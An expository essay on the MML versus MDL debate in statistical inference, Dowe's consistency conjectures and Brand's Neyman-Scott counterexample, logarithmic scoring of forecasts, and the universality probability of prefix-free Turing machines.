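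That answer does not help when the density cannot be normalised. Suppose an experimenter repeats a trial with success probability p until the first success, which comes on trial N. The probability of this is p(1−p)^(N−1), which is highest at p = 1/N, where it is at least 1/(eN). NML requires summing these maximum probabilities over every possible N, but the total is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The Jeffreys prior cannot be normalised either, since √F is larger than 1/p, whose integral from 0 to 1 is infinite. Wallace and Dowe proved both results for the negative binomial distribution, in which the experimenter waits for any fixed number of successes. Rissanen's remedy was to restrict the range of the parameter. Wallace and Dowe called this "arbitrary and distasteful", because different restrictions give different answers.

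In their last example, the sum C is finite. An experiment is set to stop after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, whichever comes first, and it ends with 100 successes in 469 trials. An assistant then discovers that the equipment would have broken after 500 trials, so the limit was really 500. The record is the same, but C now covers a different set of possible records, so the NML length changes. Wallace and Dowe asked why a breakdown that never happened should matter.

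Wallace and Dowe overstated the difference between the two lengths when they called it substantial. Approximating the sums gives a penalty of about 3.32 nits for the limit of 3,000 and 3.02 for the limit of 500. The gap of 0.30 nits changes the odds against a rival hypothesis by a factor of only 1.35. Their objection is still valid in principle, but it also applies to MML, because the Fisher information is also an average over data that might have occurred. They conceded this and called the effect insignificant. They were right in this example, because under a uniform prior on p, the same change of limit alters the Wallace-Freeman length by less than 0.01 nits.

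### The exchange of 1999

According to Wallace and Dowe's rejoinder, Rissanen held that MDL is better founded than MML, generally gets better results and "works in a much wider set of problems". He said that MML gives inferior results or fails completely for non-parametric classes, which no fixed number of parameters can describe. He also pointed out that MDL can compress data further than MML.

Wallace and Dowe agreed that a two-part message is redundant as an encoding of the data alone, but replied that it has to be, because it also contains estimates that cannot be deduced from the data. They called this "a difference of objective, not a contradiction". On scope, they answered that MML can select either a class or a single hypothesis, and that Rissanen had given no example of the alleged failure. They also claimed that MML is both consistent and invariant, but Brand (2016) has since disputed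 its consistency in a well-known test case, in *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott*.

Wallace and Dowe offered the uniform and negative binomial problems as examples where MML outperforms MDL. The negative binomial is a fair choice, since NML gives no answer there. The uniform problem is less convincing, because MML does better on it only with the three-part code, which Wallace and Dowe had devised while writing their comments. The standard MML approximation does worse on it than complete coding.

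The statistician Philip Dawid also commented, and according to the rejoinder he found Rissanen's restrictions on the parameters "unsatisfying" and suggested ways to rescue NML. He observed that the dependence on stopping rules disappears if one predicts the data one item at a time. Wallace and Dowe replied that the result then depends on the order of the items, which is a problem when the data have no natural order. Dawid was pessimistic about coding-based methods in general. Wallace and Dowe admitted that conventional statistics might have achieved many of the same successes with hindsight, but pointed out that it had not produced such a general method in many decades.

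Bertrand Clarke saw less conflict between MML and MDL. In *Discussion of the Papers by Rissanen, and by Wallace and Dowe*, he put both in a single family of methods based on two-stage coding. The other two families were those of the Akaike criterion, which penalises a model by its number of parameters, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which multiplies that number by log n for n observations. He argued that Rissanen's approach is compatible with a Bayesian one if we read the Jeffreys prior as the code lengths of a first stage.

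Wallace and Dowe welcomed this. They wrote that MDL and MML "agree on many, many points", and that the disagreements would seem rare and minor to someone who knew little about either.

### What MDL researchers did about it

Wallace and Dowe had suggested that predictive coding suited the aims of MDL better than NML did. Predictive coding encodes each observation using an estimate made from the earlier ones, and needs no density over the parameters. In *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity*, De Rooij and Grünwald (2005) tested predictive coding and other remedies on a problem where NML's penalty is infinite. They simulated small samples from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution (the simplest negative binomial) and used each method to infer which distribution had generated the data.

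Predictive coding did surprisingly badly. With a mean of 4 and samples of 30, it was about seven times as likely to mistake Poisson data for geometric as to mistake geometric data for Poisson. Picking the better-fitting distribution had the opposite bias, by about four to one at a mean of 4 and twenty to one at a mean of 16.

Restricting the parameter gave results that ranged from good to very bad, depending on the limit. The formulas give the Poisson model a handicap of 0.53 nits if the mean can be at most 10, and 2.03 nits if it can be as high as 1,000. That difference of 1.5 nits shifts the odds by a factor of about 4.5, which supports Wallace and Dowe's complaint about arbitrary restrictions. The most dependable method was Bayesian. It started from the Jeffreys prior, which cannot be normalised here, used the first observation to turn it into a proper distribution, and measured the description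 length of the remaining observations.

In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) concede the main point, that the NML sum or integral is ill-defined for just about every parametric model whose outcomes are unbounded. They call restricting the parameters "not satisfactory" because nobody knows where to put the boundaries. Instead, they multiply each probability by a "luckiness function" v(θ) before maximising and summing. The user chooses v so that the total is finite. Lucky data, which fit a θ with a high v, get a short code.

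By default, they recommend letting the first few observations determine v, as Grünwald had argued in the 2007 book *The Minimum Description Length Principle*. In the waiting-time example, suppose the first success came on the first trial. That observation has probability p, so v(p) = p. The largest weighted probability of a second wait of N trials then falls roughly as 1/N² instead of 1/N, so the sum is finite. However, the answer now depends on which observation comes first, an objection Wallace and Dowe had raised with Dawid.

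NML also depends on how long the experiment will run. It gives heads on the first two tosses of a coin a probability of 0.400 if the coin is tossed only twice, but 0.397 if a third toss is to follow. In *Conditional NML Universal Models*, Rissanen and Roos treated this as a shortcoming and proposed a version that gives consistent predictions from one toss to the next.

MDL can also use a luckiness function to estimate θ, by choosing the value that maximises f(x|θ)v(θ). Grünwald and Roos report that the consistency and convergence results for two-part estimators also hold for these estimates, and conclude that the mathematics does not require a two-part code. This weakens Dowe's case for two-part codes, which relied on results of this kind. It also brings MDL very close to MML, because when v(θ) = h(θ)/√F(θ), where h is the prior, the MDL estimate is exactly the Wallace-Freeman estimate.

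Makalic and Schmidt, who work with MML, still describe MDL as non-Bayesian and closed to prior information. Grünwald and Roos agree that a luckiness function is not a prior, because it need not be normalisable and can express a hope instead of a belief. For example, someone may favour a model with few variables because it would be useful if it predicted well, while thinking it almost certainly false. But they also say that the user has to choose the function, and that the choice is often partly subjective.

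## Dowe's own results and his 2008 survey of Wallace

Wallace took 35 years to write *Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length* (2005). In the preface, he thanked many colleagues "and especially David Dowe", whom he credited with widening MML's range of applications and developing new approximations for message lengths and estimates.

The applications extended MML to new kinds of model. In 1992 Jonathan Oliver, Dowe and Wallace used it to infer decision graphs. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, and some simple rules force it to repeat tests on different branches. For the rule "A and B, or else C and D", a tree that starts with A must test C and D in two places, once for cases without A and once for cases with A but without B. A decision graph lets these two branches join, so the message describes the tests for C and D only once.

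By 2000 Wallace and Dowe had extended Snob, the program that had sorted the seal skulls, to handle counts and angles. Angles describe how a protein's chain bends. In *Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference*, Dowe (2008) reports that clustering with MML software suggested that when a protein folds, helices and extended strands form first and the turns between them adjust afterwards. Medical researchers used MML to classify grieving families and sub-groups within autism.

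In 1996, Dowe, Oliver and Wallace worked on the spherical Fisher distribution, which describes directions in space that cluster around a mean direction. Its concentration parameter is larger when the directions cluster more tightly. Maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameter values under which the data are most probable, does badly on small samples. It gives an infinite estimate of the concentration from a single observed direction. MML gives a finite estimate if the prior makes extreme concentrations improbable.

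In 1997 and 1998, Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek also proposed adding a compression test to Alan Turing's conversational test of machine intelligence. They argued that finding a short two-part message requires inductive learning.

### Choosing a region instead of a spacing

The Wallace-Freeman formula rounds an estimate to a spacing that depends on the Fisher information. It works well if the prior is nearly flat across that spacing and the code length of the data curves in a regular way. Dowe's approximation, known as I1D or MMLD, needs neither assumption. The user chooses a region R of parameter values and adds two terms:

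−log(prior probability of R) + average of −log f(x|θ) over R

The average weights each θ by its prior. A larger region has a shorter code, but it includes values that fit the data less well. The best region has the smallest total message length.

A value belongs in the region if its code length for the data is at most one nit above the region's average. To see why, suppose the region has prior probability P and the data's average code length over it is A nits. Adding a small patch with prior probability ε, where the data take L nits, lowers the first term, −ln P, by about ε/P and changes the second term, A, by about ε(L − A)/P. The total therefore falls if L − A is less than 1.

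For 70 heads in 100 tosses, with a uniform prior, the region runs from a bias of about 0.617 to about 0.775. Stating the region takes 1.85 nits and encoding the data takes 61.58 on average, for a total of 63.43. The Wallace-Freeman formula gave the same total. We should expect this because, when the prior is flat and the code length is a parabola, Dowe's rule gives a region of width √(12/F), which is exactly the Wallace-Freeman spacing.

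The two methods differ on irregular problems. In the uniform problem of 1999, where the Wallace-Freeman formula gives no answer, ten measurements spanning 0.8 left an interval of width 0.2 for the unknown centre, out of a prior range of 100. Under I1D, the data take 69.08 nits to encode with any centre in the interval and are impossible with any centre outside it. The region is therefore the whole interval, which takes log 500 = 6.21 nits to state. The total is 75.29 nits, the same as the one-part code and 5.3 nits shorter than the simple two-part message.

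I1D has its own drawbacks. It gives a region, so anyone who needs a single estimate still has to choose one from it. The receiver also can't know the region before seeing the data, so the total only approximates the length of a message one could send.

Like the Wallace-Freeman length, the total is invariant, because neither the prior probability of a region nor the average over it depends on the units. Dowe points out that a method without this property might estimate a cube's side as 0.98, the area of its face as 1.03 and its volume as 0.97, though no cube has those three measurements.

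### Many groups and one variance

Maximum likelihood is also invariant, so Dowe's case for preferring MML rests on consistency. His main example is a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Someone measures the heights of N people, J times each, with an instrument whose errors have an unknown variance σ², and must estimate both σ² and each person's height.

Maximum likelihood estimates each person's height by the average of their measurements, and σ² by s², the average squared deviation of the measurements from those averages. This s² tends to be too low because each average lies closer to that person's measurements than the true height does. With two measurements, x and y, the squared deviations from their average add up to (x − y)²/2, whose expected value is σ². Maximum likelihood divides this sum by 2, the number of measurements, so the expected value of its estimate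 is σ²/2. With J measurements per person, the estimate converges to (J − 1)/J times the true variance as the number of people grows. Measuring more people doesn't correct the error, because each new person adds another unknown height.

Dowe and Wallace gave an MML answer in 1997. They took a prior that is uniform in each height and proportional to 1/σ. The terms of the Wallace-Freeman length that depend on σ are then

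log σ − (N + 1) log σ + NJ log σ + NJs²/(2σ²)

The first term comes from the prior, the second from the Fisher information and the other two from the data. The sum is smallest when σ² = Js²/(J − 1), which removes the bias exactly. With J = 2, MML doubles the maximum likelihood estimate of σ². Most of this correction comes from the second term. If the instrument is noisy, the sender can state each of the N heights less precisely, so a larger σ makes the first part of the message shorter.

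Dowe saw this as one case of a wider problem, in which the number of parameters grows with the data and the amount of data per parameter never exceeds some limit. For example, if N people sit J aptitude tests, each person's ability is another parameter. Such cases led to a conjecture, first published in 1998, that only MML and very closely related Bayesian methods are in general both consistent and invariant. Dowe later added a fallback conjecture that if any non-Bayesian method is both, it will be far less efficient than MML.

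Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, argues that the failure arises because the model is ill-defined, and that maximum likelihood is consistent and asymptotically efficient once the model is recast. The case of two measurements per person shows how this could work. The difference between the two measurements has mean zero and variance 2σ² whatever the person's height, so maximum likelihood can estimate σ² from the differences alone. The estimate is 2s², the same as the MML estimate.

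So the Neyman-Scott problem can't support even the back-up conjecture if the goal is only to estimate σ. Dowe's case has to be about estimating σ and the heights together, since the differences contain no information about the heights. That is a reasonable goal, as in the aptitude example, where the purpose of the tests may be to measure people's abilities.

### Brand's counterexample

Dowe wrote in 2008 that MML "is statistically consistent on all of these problems", without mentioning the prior. Neyman and Scott's problem doesn't specify a prior, and Brand, who also worked at Monash, showed in 2016 that whether MML is consistent on it depends on which prior one adds.

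Brand's prior is proportional to 1/σ^(N+1) instead of 1/σ. It is uniform in the heights when they are measured in units of σ, so it links the spread of people's heights to the error of the instrument. The first term of the message length becomes (N + 1) log σ, which cancels the term from the Fisher information. The rest of the message length is smallest at σ² = s², so the MML estimate has the same bias as maximum likelihood.

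That calculation concerns the Wallace-Freeman approximation, but Brand proved that the exact method, strict MML, does no better. Under this prior, shifting or rescaling all the data and parameters together leaves the problem unchanged, so no data set is special. Brand used this symmetry to show that the strict MML estimate must also be s². This was the first explicit strict MML solution for a natural problem with many parameters.

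The results for the original prior are more favourable to MML. Brand confirmed that the Wallace-Freeman estimate is consistent under that prior. Brand also found a mistake in the proof in Wallace's book that another approximation, Ideal Group, is consistent, and gave a new proof. Brand listed the consistency of strict MML under the same prior as unknown.

The counterexample's importance depends on whether its prior is sensible. Brand writes that the prior is "in no way pathological" and can't be the cause of the failure, because the same failure occurs under the original prior if each measurement has mean μσ instead of μ. But this is the same problem with the parameters renamed, so it doesn't rule out the prior as the cause.

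The fault, however, lies more with Brand's prior than with the two-part message, because the full posterior is wrong in the same way as the MML estimate. If we average over all the possible heights, as an ordinary Bayesian would, the prior gives σ a posterior density proportional to σ^(−NJ−1) exp(−NJs²/(2σ²)). As N grows, this density also concentrates around σ² = s². Each additional person adds another factor of 1/σ to the prior, so the prior continues to favour small values of σ however many people are measured.

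MML users have another reason to reject Brand's prior. It is the Jeffreys prior for this problem, and Wallace and Dowe objected in 1999 to priors that depend on the design of the experiment. But the Wallace-Freeman estimate matches maximum likelihood under any Jeffreys prior, as it did for coins. Brand notes that every problem where maximum likelihood fails therefore has some prior under which this form of MML fails too.

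Still, Brand set out to refute the claim that MML is consistent in general, and that claim is false. To be true, it needs a condition on the prior that Dowe's conjecture does not include. The "only" in the conjecture is also hard to test because nobody has said which methods count as very closely related to MML.

### The 2008 foreword

*The Computer Journal* devoted its September 2008 issue to Wallace's memory. Dowe's *Foreword re C. S. Wallace* (2008) fills 38 pages of it and has more than 200 footnotes. Dowe told a classification mailing list that the foreword was an attempt to survey Wallace's career and work, with a particular focus on MML. On a memorial web page, *Christopher S. Wallace*, he wrote that as far as he knew the foreword cites every paper Wallace wrote and every thesis he supervised. Dowe's *Christopher S. Wallace publications* lists papers on subjects well beyond statistics,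 including fast multiplication algorithms, hardware, pseudorandom numbers and operating systems.

Dowe also made research claims in the foreword, including the back-up conjecture, and his later papers often cite its footnotes for these claims. One footnote gives what he called an apparent uniqueness result for logarithmic scoring, which gives a probabilistic forecast a score of c + log p, where p is the probability the forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred and c is a constant.

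A competition at Monash has scored forecasts of Australian Football League matches this way since 1995, using c = 1 and logarithms to base 2. Someone who gives a team an 80% chance gains 0.68 if it wins and loses 1.32 if it doesn't. The score is 1 minus the number of bits needed to encode the result using the forecaster's probabilities, so the winner is the person whose forecasts would compress the season's results the most.

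Under logarithmic scoring, forecasters do best on average by stating the true probabilities, if they know them. The same is true under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, although Dowe suggests at one point that only logarithmic scoring has this property. His stronger claim is about how one frames the question.

Suppose a forecaster gives four teams, A, B, C and D, chances of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of winning a tournament, and D wins. We could ask first which pair the winner is in, A and B or C and D, and then which team in that pair won. A forecaster who always backs the likelier answer gets both questions wrong. If we pair A with D and B with C instead, the forecaster gets only the first question right. Counting right answers therefore gives either 0 or 1 out of 2 for the same beliefs and result, depending on how we pair the teams.

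Logarithmic scores (with c = 0) don't have this problem:

| Questions | First answer | Second answer | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four? | log₂ 0.15 = −2.74 | none | −2.74 |
| A or B against C or D, then which? | log₂ 0.35 = −1.51 | log₂ 0.429 = −1.22 | −2.74 |
| A or D against B or C, then which? | log₂ 0.55 = −0.86 | log₂ 0.273 = −1.87 | −2.74 |

(The last digits differ slightly because of rounding.) The logarithm is the only score of this kind because, when we split a question, the probabilities multiply and the scores add, and only logarithms turn products into sums, if we leave aside wildly irregular functions. This is a good argument for logarithmic scoring as a general measure of forecasts. It is weaker for a particular decision, such as whether to send a patient to hospital, where the framing is fixed and some mistakes do much more harm than others.

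### Wallace's universality probability

The foreword also recorded a question of Wallace's about Turing machines. A universal machine fed random bits remains universal as long as some further input could make it imitate any machine we like. The universality probability is the chance that it remains universal forever. Wallace believed this was zero. His intuition was that an individual who keeps accumulating information will eventually, with probability 1, lose universality.

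In *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine*, Barmpalias and Dowe (2012) proved Wallace wrong by showing that the universality probability of every universal machine lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The probability can't be 1, because a universal machine halts on some inputs and can't imitate anything after that. If it halts on some 5-bit input, for example, the probability is at most 31/32.

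To show that the probability isn't 0, Barmpalias and Dowe built a machine in stages. At stage s, they take each string of s bits that earlier stages have not used up, extend it to more than 2s + 2 bits, and put a complete copy of a universal machine there, so that entering the longer string followed by any program runs that program. They count the longer string as used. Stage s extends at most 2^s strings, and a random input begins with any particular one of the longer strings with probability below 2^(−2s−2). Stage s therefore uses up less than 2^(−s−2) of the possible inputs, and all the stages together use up less than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

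So more than half of all random inputs never run into a used string. On such an input, the machine stays universal forever, because however many bits it has read, some continuation still leads to a copy of the universal machine. Any other universal machine can simulate this one after reading some prefix of k bits, so the other machine's universality probability is more than 2^(−k)/2.

The value depends on the machine and can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Barmpalias and Dowe also worked out what kind of number it is by comparing it with Gregory Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is random. In *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, Barmpalias (2017) describes Omega as a compressed version of the list of all programs that halt. No program can compress Omega's opening digits by more than a fixed number of bits.

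The universality probability is random in a stronger sense. Suppose machines have an oracle, a device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. These machines have their own halting problem, which a second oracle could solve. Machines with the second oracle have another, which a third could solve. Even with the third oracle, no program can compress the digits of the universality probability by more than a fixed amount.

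In one sense, Wallace's intuition was right. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence generic if, roughly, it eventually meets every simply described condition that can still be met at every point along it. Some further input can always make a machine that is still universal halt, so a generic input eventually does. Barmpalias and Dowe conclude that no generic input preserves universality, though tossing a fair coin forever produces a generic input with probability zero.
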